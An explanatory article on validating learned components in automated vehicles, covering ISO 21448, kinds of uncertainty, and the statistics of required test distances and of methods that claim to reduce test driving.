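# Validating learned components in automated vehicles: how test effort is reduced under uncertainty

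## What has to be validated, and why uncertainty makes it hard

In an automated vehicle, sensors, computers and software do part or all of the driving. Much of that software is machine-learned, meaning that engineers train a model on recorded examples instead of writing rules for its behaviour. Before release, the manufacturer has to validate the vehicle, which means showing that it is acceptably safe on real roads. Learned components make validation difficult because they fail rarely, often in circumstances that nobody thought to list.

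SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels by who performs which part of the driving task. The fallback is whoever must respond when the system fails or reaches its limits.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
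|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A user ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The main step for safety is between Levels 2 and 3, because up to Level 2 a driver watches the road and can catch the system's errors, while from Level 3 on the system monitors the road itself. The levels describe a system's design, so a Level 4 label doesn't indicate how well the system drives. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it intervenes only briefly, but it raises the same validation problems.

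The last column refers to the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and traffic the engineers design the system for. One of SAE International's examples is a feature that works only in slow freeway traffic, in fair weather, with good lane markings. Another is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

### One crossing, from sensor to brake

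Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat steps out from behind a parked van 15 minutes after sunset. An automated car is 40 metres away, travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second. If it brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of half a second, it needs about 21 metres to stop. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.4 seconds, for the software to recognise what is happening.

The traditional design divides the work among modules. As *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes it, perception uses sensor data to identify objects and their class, position and velocity, and prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. At the crossing, perception should detect a pedestrian moving left to right, prediction should forecast that she will be in the car's lane in two seconds, and planning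 should brake.

An early error passes down this chain. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) gives the example of a pedestrian who is standing still while the perception algorithm forms hypotheses about her state. The dangerous error is the reverse, in which perception reports a walking pedestrian as standing. The prediction module then predicts that she will stay at the kerb and the planner maintains the vehicle's speed, although both modules have worked correctly on the false input.

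*Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists this accumulation of errors among the weaknesses of the modular design. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that developers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with planning. At the crossing, for example, a score that counts missed frames would be the same whether the detector missed the woman for half a second at 40 metres or at 22 metres. The miss at 40 metres is harmless because the car has 1.4 seconds to spare, but the miss at 22 metres causes a collision.

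The main alternative is end-to-end driving, in which developers train the whole chain together, from raw sensor data to the vehicle's path, so that every part is optimised for the final driving behaviour. Some of these systems still contain recognisable perception and prediction stages. Where they don't, testers have no list of detected objects to compare with the scene, so most of the evidence has to come from what the car does.

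### A requirement that nobody can finish writing

In verification, engineers run pass-or-fail checks of the system under test (the component or vehicle whose safety is in question) against its written requirements. In validation, they ask whether a system that passes is acceptably safe in the traffic it will meet. A vehicle can pass every check and still be dangerous if the requirements left something out. According to *Focus area IV*, a project description from THI, the technical university in Ingolstadt, specifications are often incomplete because no one can account for every traffic situation in advance.

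The requirement "detect every pedestrian" is incomplete. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, but it is unclear whether this includes a woman with one foot still on the kerb, a man pushing a bicycle, or a child on a toy scooter. The requirement also needs a distance at which pedestrians must be detected, a maximum delay, and an allowance for people who are completely hidden, for example by a van.

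*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) gives a more exact criterion, under which a pedestrian detection counts as safe if the network's box strictly contains the box drawn by a human labeller. A computer can check this, but the criterion only addresses imprecise boxes around unobstructed pedestrians that the network has already detected. A network that drew one box around the entire image would also satisfy it.

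Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found a similar problem when they tested a car detector for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Their target limited the share of wrong detections among those that reach the planner. The detector could meet it by discarding uncertain detections, and even a detector that reported nothing would meet it. When they reused discard thresholds under other conditions, the thresholds that still met the limit also discarded most of the correct detections.

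Where the written requirements for a learned model are incomplete, the training examples determine what it learns. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) treats the training data as an implicit, imprecise specification of what perception should detect. If the labellers marked people at the kerb in some recordings and skipped them in others, the model learns some mixture of the two, and no document records what that mixture is.

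Engineers can still state the form of the claim they want to make. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) sets it out as a contract: for every input that satisfies the assumptions A (about the ODD and the sensors, for instance), the output must satisfy the guarantees G, such as locating a hazardous object to within 20 centimetres. Since some errors always remain in a realistic model, the usable version is a probability:

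P(G broken | A holds) ≤ r

Here r is the highest acceptable failure rate. A, G and the probability all present difficulties. Nobody can describe the inputs of urban traffic completely. The guarantees for a perception model are stand-ins for the real goal that the car doesn't hit anyone. The probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs on the road, which is imperfectly known.

### Hazards without a fault

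ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the standard written for this problem. It defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies in the specification or performance of the system. ISO is preparing a second edition, which the Serbian standards institute's catalogue lists as a working draft, with the date 3 July 2026. The older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a dead camera or a software bug, but at the crossing the camera works and the code runs as written. The model still fails to recognise a dark coat in poor light.

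ISO 21448 breaks such an event into parts. The model's weakness with dark clothing is the insufficiency. Dusk, the coat and the van together form the triggering condition, the circumstances that turn the weakness into hazardous behaviour. The hazardous behaviour is the vehicle driving on when it should brake. Whether harm follows also depends on other things, including whether the woman jumps back.

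Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, go through the standard clause by clause. Engineers start from the specification and look for hazardous behaviours. They drop a behaviour from the analysis only if each of its hazards is generally controllable or causes no harm. Braking for an object that isn't there stays in the analysis, because the car behind may hit the vehicle. For the remaining behaviours, they set an acceptance criterion, which is the highest acceptable rate of harm or hazardous behaviour. They then search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. If they find too much risk, they change the system and start again. Otherwise, they choose test methods and set validation targets, the concrete results that would show the system meets the criterion.

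The tests have to cover both unsafe scenarios that engineers already know about and ones they don't. Once engineers know that dark coats at dusk cause trouble, they can stage the crossing on a proving ground, vary it in simulation, add training data and test again. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes this process using the standard's categories. A simulation exposes an unknown, unsafe scenario, engineers record it, which makes it known and unsafe, and a successful remedy makes it known and safe.

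Engineers cannot write tests for unknown scenarios, because these involve triggering conditions that nobody has imagined. They can instead expose the vehicle to a great deal of ordinary traffic and see how often something unexpected goes wrong. ISO 21448 therefore recommends exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests for unknown scenarios, and it requires monitoring after release. Unknown scenarios are the main reason it takes so much evidence to bound the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures.

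Residual risk is an average. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish microscopic risk, which the system poses in a single scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average risk it imposes on society, such as the rate of fatal accidents. If a vehicle meets a scenario f times per kilometre and fails with probability p each time, its average failure rate per kilometre is the sum of f × p over all scenarios.

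An invented example shows how the miss rate depends on both p, the probability of missing a pedestrian at a crossing, and f, how often the vehicle meets such a crossing. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 at dusk crossings and the vehicle meets one of these every 100 km, it produces one miss per 100,000 km. By day the detector misses one in 100,000 but meets a crossing every 10 km, which produces one miss per million kilometres. The dusk crossings are ten times rarer and still cause ten times as many misses. If the fleet moves to a city where people walk home after sunset for half the year, the average miss rate rises although the software hasn't changed. A staged test of the dusk crossing measures only p, while a long drive measures the combined rate and may not include enough of these crossings to show where the misses come from.

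### Four uncertainties at the same crossing

People use the word "uncertainty" for at least four different things in this field. They call for different remedies, so confusing them wastes money.

Some uncertainty comes from the input. At 40 metres, in fading light, the woman may appear as a few dozen dark pixels against a dark hedge, half hidden by the van. A rubbish bin could produce the same pixels. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data does not remove. Czarnecki and Salay trace it to the scene (distance, occlusion, lighting, clutter) and to the sensor (range, resolution, noise). Using a different sensor or driving more slowly may help.

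Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty in the model, which more training examples of the right kind can reduce. A pedestrian pushing a pram at dusk may stand out so clearly against a white wall that any human would recognise her. But if the training set contained almost no prams at dusk, the network's output is close to arbitrary, and it may still have a high confidence score. Engineers can look for signs of this uncertainty, for instance by checking whether several separately trained networks give different outputs.

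The specification can also be uncertain. One labeller marks the woman at the kerb in the recording as a pedestrian, while another doesn't because she isn't yet in the road. Similarly, if the manufacturer has limited the operational design domain (ODD) to daylight, it is unclear whether the crossing falls within it a quarter of an hour after sunset. A better network cannot settle either question. Somebody has to decide, write the decision down and relabel the data. Until then, any error rate is measured against a vague specification.

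The last kind of uncertainty is in the tester's estimate of the failure rate. If a detector misses two pedestrians in 1,000 independent staged crossings at dusk, the observed miss rate is 0.2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%. This uncertainty would remain even if the detector were perfectly consistent and the requirement perfectly clear. More tests narrow the interval, provided they are independent. The 50 frames in a five-second video of one pedestrian crossing, for example, count as only one independent test.

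Patel and Jung's data show how much that proviso matters. They tested whether a detector that met a performance target in one condition also met it in another, such as rain or long distance. When they counted single frames as independent, they found cases in which the detector no longer met the target. They then analyzed the same recordings by counting whole sequences, as the dependence between frames requires. Neither KITTI nor nuScenes, two widely used public datasets, had enough sequences to establish that any of the target limits was met, and no change of condition showed a clear failure either.

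A large sample doesn't solve the other problems. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* distinguishes the failure rate that engineers estimate from their samples from the rate that occurs in operation. Part of the gap between them is statistical and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part comes from assumptions, such as treating every input in the test set as equally likely. If the test set has too few crossings at dusk, adding a million images drawn in the same way will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the mix of traffic it is based on.

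### What counts as a saving

Validation effort is everything that goes into producing the evidence, including kilometres on public roads, days on a proving ground, simulation runs and hours of labelling. Betschinske and colleagues define reducing it as reaching the same level of confidence with less effort, without compromising safety. The claim must also stay the same. If the claim is "at most one miss in 100 dusk crossings, with 95% confidence", a programme that takes less effort is more efficient only if it supports the same rate, in the same setting, with the same confidence.

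Staging dusk crossings instead of driving around until they occur can reduce test effort without weakening the claim. So can dropping a test whose result the engineers already have good reason to predict. Reporting the result at 80% confidence also reduces the effort, but it weakens the claim. Excluding dusk from the ODD may be sensible, but the manufacturer's claim then covers fewer situations. Counting the 50 frames of one woman as 50 trials is a mistake that only appears to make the test programme more efficient.

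Betschinske and colleagues cite a draft of the technical specification ISO/TS 5083, which suggested that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. They also point out that applying the Level 2 derivation to higher levels gives a distance too long to drive in practice. The draft's distance is feasible to drive, but that is not evidence of safety, and at Level 3 no driver is watching the road. Unless simulation, track tests or other evidence makes up the difference, the shorter distance supports only a weaker safety claim.

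## How many kilometres a safety claim requires

Manufacturers traditionally bound residual risk with field operational tests, in which they drive the real vehicle in ordinary traffic and count how often something goes wrong. The distance required depends on the acceptance criterion and how much confidence the manufacturer wants in the result. An annex of ISO 21448 calculates this distance for automatic emergency braking, and Betschinske and colleagues use that calculation as the baseline for judging every proposal to drive less.

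### From a benchmark to a distance

In the annex's example, the hazardous behaviour is braking for an object that isn't there. The system must not do this more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Engineers calculate the distance per collision by dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year. To be conservative, they use the upper bound for the distance and the lower bound for the collisions. They can then apply a safety factor to make the criterion stricter.

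In an invented example, a country's vehicles drive 700 billion km a year and have 350,000 rear-end collisions, or one per 2 million km. With a safety factor of 2, the acceptance criterion A is one unnecessary braking event per 4 million km.

The benchmark is too strict in that many cases of unneeded braking end without a collision. Betschinske and colleagues read it as requiring the system to cause no more collisions than it could prevent. Real systems don't prevent every rear-end collision, so the benchmark may also be too lenient.

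To get from A to a distance, the engineers need a statistical model. The annex uses the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events occur independently of each other, never two at once, and at a constant average rate R per kilometre. The probability of driving d kilometres without any event is then:

P(no event) = exp(−R d)

The test starts from the assumption that the system is worse than the criterion allows, and the manufacturer has to refute this. A system exactly at the limit, with R = A, completes the drive without an event with probability exp(−A d), and a worse system has a smaller chance. If the engineers accept a probability α of passing an unacceptable system, they need exp(−A d) to be no larger than α. Solving for the distance gives the validation target:

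d = −ln(α) / A

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is 3.0, so the vehicle has to drive three times the average distance between events at the limit. In the invented country, that is 12 million km.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the failure rate is constant. The rate changes with the mix of scenarios, so the formula holds only if the test routes contain rain, dusk and pedestrians in the same proportions as customers' driving. Twelve million kilometres on a dry motorway would meet the formula's distance requirement but provide little evidence about safety in a city in November.

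### The price of confidence

ISO 21448 requires a safety factor of at least 1 but sets no confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the example in the standard uses 67%. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock note that the automotive industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At 50% confidence, a system exactly at the limit passes half the time.

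The table gives the distance for several confidence levels, first as a multiple of 1/A and then for a limit of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the latest full-year US rate.

| Confidence | Distance as a multiple of 1/A | Million miles | Million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 63 | 101 |
| 63% | 0.99 | 90 | 145 |
| 67% | 1.11 | 101 | 162 |
| 80% | 1.61 | 146 | 235 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 209 | 337 |
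| 95% | 3.00 | 272 | 438 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 419 | 674 |

Betschinske and colleagues write that raising the confidence level from 67% to 99% multiplies the required test distance by 4.6. Their own formula gives a factor of 4.2 for that increase, and 4.6 for an increase from 63% to 99%. The error doesn't affect their argument, but the figure is worth recomputing before budgeting a test programme.

### The human death rate as a benchmark

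The emergency-braking example compares the system with human drivers, but ISO 21448 allows several principles for deciding what risk is acceptable. Under a positive risk balance, the system must prevent more harm than it causes. The French principle GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as good as comparable existing ones. Minimal endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate in the population. Under ALARP, the manufacturer must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably possible.

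The choice of safety target can change the required distance by orders of magnitude. In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) considered a hypothetical target borrowed from civil aviation, one fatal accident per billion hours. They found that demonstrating this would take about 2 billion accident-free hours, or some 228,000 years of nonstop driving by one car. They call this the *Absicherungsfalle*, or approval trap.

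Matching human drivers is an easier target, and Kalra and Paddock's report is the standard reference for it. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

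The current figure is almost the same. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) that the rate was 1.10 in 2025, which gives 272 million miles, or 438 million km. The 2024 rate of 1.19 gives about 250 million miles. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports an early NHTSA estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. This isn't comparable with a full-year rate, because the rate usually rises in the second half. In 2025 it was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two.

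The lower the human fatality rate used as a benchmark, the more test miles are required. At the 2021 rate of 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement would have been only 217 million miles. The rate varies even more by state. NHTSA's 2025 estimates range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, which correspond to 637 million and 188 million test miles. A manufacturer whose ODD is limited to Rhode Island can't fairly use the national average as its benchmark, let alone New Mexico's rate.

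A failure-free drive is also the cheapest case. Kalra and Paddock asked two harder questions as well, with the following results in miles:

| Claim at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the rate, with no event in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
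| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row requires so many miles because testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to know the death rate to within 20%. The distance in the third row gives a fleet that really is 20% better an 80% chance of passing. If the fleet were only 5% better, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

These figures are optimistic in some ways. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as exactly known, although human driving changes and many injuries and minor crashes go unreported. Deaths also fit the Poisson model imperfectly, since one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead would fix that but increase the required distance, because there are fewer fatal crashes than deaths. Test cars also carry trained operators who take over when a crash threatens, so the developer has to work out afterwards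 what the car would have done.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety from deaths and injuries before release. Their arithmetic for deaths is hard to dispute. For reported crashes and injuries, their table shows that a failure-free demonstration is feasible, though a new vehicle is unlikely to drive 1.6 million miles without any crash. Commercial fleets now drive much farther than 100 test cars could, but the evidence they provide only becomes available after release, too late to justify it.

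### What a failure costs

In the basic test, a single event means failure. The engineers then have to modify the system, depending on how severe the event was, and start a new test from zero. Even a system with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of driving 3.0/A without an event. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the permitted rate.

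The manufacturer can decide before testing to allow some failures. The test distance calculated with the Poisson formula then increases with each additional failure allowed, but a good system is more likely to pass.

| Events permitted | Distance at 95% confidence | Chance of passing at half the permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/A | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7/A | 31% |
| 2 | 6.3/A | 39% |
| 5 | 10.5/A | 57% |
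| 10 | 17.0/A | 77% |

The engineers have to choose the row before they start. Suppose they plan a failure-free test of 3.0/A, see one event, and decide to drive on to 4.7/A, where the table allows one. Each row alone holds the error at 5%, but a system at the limit now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing is 7.6%. A second extension, to 6.3/A with two events allowed, raises the probability to 9.4%. If the engineers keep extending the test in this way, a system at the limit will eventually pass with certainty.

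Restarting has a similar weakness, because every new test gives an unacceptable system another chance of up to 5% of passing. If the modifications don't improve a system at the limit, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts and a 40% chance in ten. So a report of a passed test needs to state how many tests came before it and what the engineers changed each time.

### Testing in sequence

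Continuing after a failure is legitimate if the rule for stopping allows for it from the start. Abraham Wald published such a rule, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. The tester picks a better rate R₁ that the system is hoped to achieve and keeps comparing how well R₁ and the limit A explain the data so far. After k events in d kilometres, the ratio of the two likelihoods is:

L = (R₁/A)^k × exp((A − R₁) d)

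Every kilometre without an event raises the ratio L, and every event lowers it. The system passes when L is high enough and fails when L is low enough. If passing requires L to reach 1/α, which is 20 at 95% confidence, the chance that a system whose event rate is at the limit ever passes is at most α.

If R₁ is set to a tenth of the permitted rate A, a system with no events passes after a distance of 3.3/A. Each event adds about 2.6/A to the required distance but doesn't end the test. A system whose true failure rate is a tenth of A needs 4.5/A on average, or about 410 million miles if A is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

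The required distance depends heavily on R₁. If the tester sets R₁ to half of A, a system without events has to drive 6.0/A to pass, but each event adds only 1.4/A. A system that fails at half the permitted rate then needs almost 20/A on average to pass. If R₁ were a tenth of A, each event would add more distance than the same system typically drives before the next one, so it would probably never pass.

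If a system never fails, neither version is shorter than the basic test, and no other design with the same guarantee can be. A system at the limit covers d kilometres without an event with probability exp(−A d). If a test lets failure-free systems pass at some d below −ln(α)/A, this probability is greater than α, so a system at the limit would pass more often than the guarantee allows. Sequential testing therefore saves effort only when events occur, by still counting the kilometres driven before them.

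Betschinske and colleagues derive a condition under which Wald's test appears to pass a system sooner with the same guarantee, but the saving comes from a weaker test. The condition is that the probability β of rejecting a good system exceeds about 92%, at α = 1%. Their formulas use Wald's usual threshold for passing, (1 − β)/α, an approximation that guarantees only that the probability of passing a bad system stays below α/(1 − β). With β at 92%, that bound is 12.5%.

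They do catch a related mistake in a 2024 proposal by Almasri and colleagues for driver assistance systems. The proposal compares a barely acceptable failure rate with a worse one, when it should compare it with a better one. The proposed test therefore needs less driving, but it doesn't limit the chance of approving a system that is slightly worse than acceptable.

### Starting from a belief

All these tests limit how often a bad system passes, but they don't give the probability that a system which has passed is good, because that also depends on the mix of systems tested. Suppose that 90 of 100 candidate systems have failure rates just over the limit and the other ten have a tenth of the permitted rate. In the basic test at 95% confidence, four or five of the bad systems and about seven of the good ones pass, so more than a third of the approved systems are unacceptable.

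Bayesian inference addresses this by starting with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the engineers believe about the failure rate before the test. They update the prior with the test data to get a posterior, and the system passes if the posterior probability of a failure rate below A is at least 95%. Betschinske and colleagues report that Littlewood and Wright derived the formula used in ISO 21448 this way in 1997.

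A flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible, requires 3.0/A without an event, the same as the ordinary test. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice when engineers claim no prior knowledge, has a density proportional to 1/√R. It therefore gives low rates more weight and requires only 1.92/A. At the 2025 US death rate, switching from the flat prior to Jeffreys' reduces the required distance from 272 million to 175 million miles. Berk and colleagues use Jeffreys' prior for their aviation target, so they need 2 billion hours rather than the 3 billion needed with a flat prior.

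The shorter test does not make the vehicle safer. A system at the limit has a 15% chance of driving 1.92/A without an event, three times the error that the ordinary test allows. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that Bayesian statistics alone do not justify a shorter test, and they recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge. The flat prior is a sensible default, but it is less neutral than it sounds, because a prior that is flat over failures per kilometre is not flat over kilometres per failure. Jeffreys' prior is equivalent on either scale.

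A prior can legitimately reduce test effort if it is based on real evidence. ISO 21448 mentions knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes and from similar systems. If a previous system drove 1/A without an event and the engineers count that distance in full, the new system needs only another 2/A. How much of that distance they may count is a judgement about how similar the two systems are, and there is no standard method for making it.

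Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues have developed a more cautious approach, conservative Bayesian inference. The engineers don't have to supply a whole distribution. They state only what they can defend, for example that they are θ sure the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement. For a drive without events, that prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit A. Reaching 95% confidence then takes:

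d = [ln 19 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (A − ε)

If ε is a tenth of A, engineers who are 50% sure beforehand that the true rate is no higher than ε need a test distance of 3.3/A, slightly more than in the ordinary test. The distance falls to 1.7/A if they are 80% sure and 0.8/A if they are 90% sure. At 95% they need no driving at all, because they already have the confidence the test was supposed to provide. The method makes the effect of prior belief easy to see, but someone still has to justify θ, the prior confidence, with evidence such as design analysis, simulation or track tests. A reviewer who accepts only 50% when the manufacturer claims 90% should ask for four times the distance.

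### Ten ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues assess ten approaches to reducing test effort, including sequential and Bayesian testing, using ISO 21448's emergency-braking example as the baseline. For each one, they ask whether the reduction can be calculated, what might make the result invalid, what is still missing for practical use, and how much the tester has to know about the system's inner workings.

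| Approach | How it would reduce driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposing the acceptance criterion | Allows for hazardous behaviour that ends without harm | The factors may depend on each other |
| Decomposing the hazardous behaviour | Counts more frequent precursors | The link to failure may differ between systems |
| Redundancy | Sets easier targets for independent channels | Channels may share failures |
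| Lower certainty | Accepts less confidence or a smaller safety factor | Weakens the claim |
| Sequential testing | Continues after an event | Loses its guarantee if set up wrongly |
| Bayesian statistics | Counts earlier knowledge | No agreed way to choose the prior |
| High-yield routes | Drives where failures are more likely, then corrects the rate | No worked method for real routes |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses | Sensitive to how engineers measure nearness |
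| Virtual field test | Reuses recorded drives for new vehicles | No published proof that data transfer to new sensors |
| Scenario-based testing | Tests selected situations on a track or in simulation | No agreed threshold for sufficient coverage |

They conclude that none of the ten can fully replace field testing, and that none is both widely accepted and fully worked out. They add that their ratings are subjective. A Continental subsidiary funded the research and employs two of the co-authors. A supplier of driver assistance systems would presumably have welcomed a shorter test.

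Lowering the required certainty is hardly a method, and the reviewers found nobody in the literature who proposes it as one. Skipping roads where the system is guaranteed to be inactive safely reduces the test distance, but choosing routes because failures happened to cluster there may only exploit a coincidence. The reviewers are most hopeful about decomposing the hazardous behaviour and about extreme value analysis, because both also help engineers understand how the system comes close to failing. Even scenario-based testing, which they expect to shape the future of the field, needs road data to show that the chosen scenarios cover what happens in traffic.

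### After a software update

The formula assumes that the same system drives the whole distance. Kalra and Paddock's fleet would take 12.5 years to cover it, and no developer leaves the software unchanged for that long. If the developer updates it every month, the 100 cars cover about 1.8 million miles between updates. If no event of the kind being counted occurs in that distance, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the version has fewer than 164 such events per 100 million miles. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so this is just enough to show that the version has fewer reported crashes than they do. The limit of 164 is about 150 times too high to show the same for deaths.

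On a strict reading, the count of test kilometres restarts at zero with each update. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can significantly alter its behaviour, so a manufacturer can't simply add up the kilometres driven by successive versions. In 2018, Berk and colleagues listed how to model system changes mathematically among the field's unsolved problems, and the later review still found no standard way to transfer knowledge from one system to the next.

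Some evidence remains valid after a software update. For example, an update doesn't change how often the vehicle encounters pedestrians crossing at dusk, unless it makes the vehicle drive elsewhere or differently. Developers also commonly replay recorded sensor data through new software, which can spare them a separate field test for each change if they have validated the replay and haven't changed the hardware. Replacing or moving a camera changes the input, so the full field test must be repeated. Recordings also become less representative as traffic changes.

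## Estimating rare failures from more frequent events

The required test distance is long because the event testers count is rare. They can shorten it by counting a more frequent event, provided they know how often it leads to the rare one. They do this by splitting the rare event into steps, testing redundant sensors separately, or extrapolating from near misses.

### From harm back to behaviour

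The emergency-braking example counted every unneeded braking event as a rear-end collision, but ISO 21448 also lets engineers allow for the many that end harmlessly. As Betschinske and colleagues set out, hazardous behaviour leads to harm only if it occurs where it can do damage (exposure), if nobody manages to prevent the outcome (lack of controllability), and if the result is serious enough to count (severity). The accepted rate of harm A and the accepted rate of hazardous behaviour R are then related by:

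A = R × P(exposed | behaviour) × P(uncontrollable | exposed) × P(severe | uncontrollable)

In the invented country, the limit was one event per 4 million km. Suppose another car is following closely in 20% of unneeded braking events, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and half of the collisions are serious enough to enter the accident statistics used to set the limit. Then 1% of unneeded braking events lead to a collision that enters those statistics. The system may therefore brake unnecessarily once per 40,000 km, and the failure-free test at 95% confidence shrinks from 12 million km to 120,000 km.

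This hundredfold saving depends on the three percentages. If the 10% comes from 50 driving-simulator trials with five collisions, its 95% upper confidence limit is 20%, and using that limit doubles the test distance. Betschinske and colleagues note that the decomposition leaves out the confidence levels of its factors. They consider this tolerable for setting a threshold, because many established benchmarks also lack confidence bounds, but they think including the confidence levels would strengthen the argument.

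The percentages can also depend on the system. If a radar registers reflections between lorries as obstacles, most of the false braking will happen in dense traffic, where another car may be following closely in 60% of cases instead of 20%. The permitted rate then drops to one event per 120,000 km. Putze and colleagues, as summarised by Betschinske and colleagues, raise this problem for systems that drive continuously and so influence the situations they encounter. They add that if several kinds of hazardous behaviour can cause the same harm, engineers have to sum their contributions.

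### Splitting the hazardous behaviour

Some hazardous behaviour can occur only after a particular trigger. A car can't miss a pedestrian if there isn't one, for example. ISO 21448 includes a method by Vaicenavicius and colleagues that uses this fact:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of the trigger × P(hazardous behaviour | trigger)

The two factors can come from different sources. Recordings from ordinary cars can show how often pedestrians cross at dusk, and staged crossings can show how often the detector misses them.

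Each factor has its own upper confidence limit. The first limit is too low with probability α₁ and the second with probability α₂. Their product can be too low only if at least one of them is, which happens with probability at most α₁ + α₂. The confidence in the product is therefore at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). Two 97.5% limits, for example, give at least 95% confidence.

Suppose the acceptance criterion is one missed pedestrian per million kilometres at dusk crossings. Recorded drives of 100,000 km contain 1,000 such crossings, which gives an upper limit of 1,064 on the expected number over that distance, or one crossing per 94 km. To meet the criterion, the detector may miss at most 94 pedestrians per million crossings. Showing this takes about 39,000 staged crossings without a miss.

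A direct road test would take 3 million km and include about 30,000 crossings. The decomposition requires more crossings and saves only the driving between them, but that saving can be large. At five minutes per crossing, the staged test takes 3,250 hours, compared with 60,000 hours of driving at 50 km/h. Engineers can also divide the permitted error unevenly. Because the recordings already give a precise count of crossings, allowing 0.5% error for the count and 4.5% for the miss probability reduces the requirement to about 34,000 staged crossings.

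The staged crossings have to resemble the real ones in clothing, light, distance and obstructions. Running the same dummy in the same coat across the track 39,000 times doesn't provide 39,000 independent trials.

### False predictions as precursors of false braking

An emergency-braking system first predicts a collision, and its decision logic then determines whether to brake. Betschinske and colleagues describe a proposal to count false collision predictions, most of which don't lead to braking. If at most one in 100 false predictions leads to braking, a limit of one false braking event per 4 million km allows one false prediction per 40,000 km. Because false predictions are more frequent, testers can measure their rate with much less driving.

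Showing at 97.5% confidence that at most one in 100 false predictions leads to braking takes 369 false predictions without a braking event. A system making false predictions at the permitted rate would need 14.8 million km to produce that many, more than the 12 million km of the direct test. Other numbers give the same result. If the rate of false predictions and the share that lead to braking are both estimated from the same drive without a false braking event, the number of false predictions cancels out, leaving the direct test at a higher confidence level. Simulations cited by Betschinske and colleagues also showed that estimating the share from field-test data takes additional driving.

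The proposed solution is to replay recordings from an older vehicle through the current software. This works if the older recordings produce the same distribution of false predictions as the new vehicle's data. Suppose the old radar produced ghost objects that vanished within a tenth of a second, so that only one in 100 triggered the brakes. If the new radar's ghosts last a second, one in ten might trigger them, and the engineers would underestimate false braking tenfold. The main obstacle is that engineers would have to prove the two datasets are equivalent, since there is no standard way to carry knowledge over from an earlier system.

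### Redundant sensors and shared errors

Redundancy could in theory reduce testing much more. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and the car brakes if either detects one. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in one case in 100 million. Demonstrating that rate directly at 95% confidence would take 300 million pedestrians without a joint miss, whereas demonstrating a rate of one in 10,000 for each sensor takes only 30,000 without a miss.

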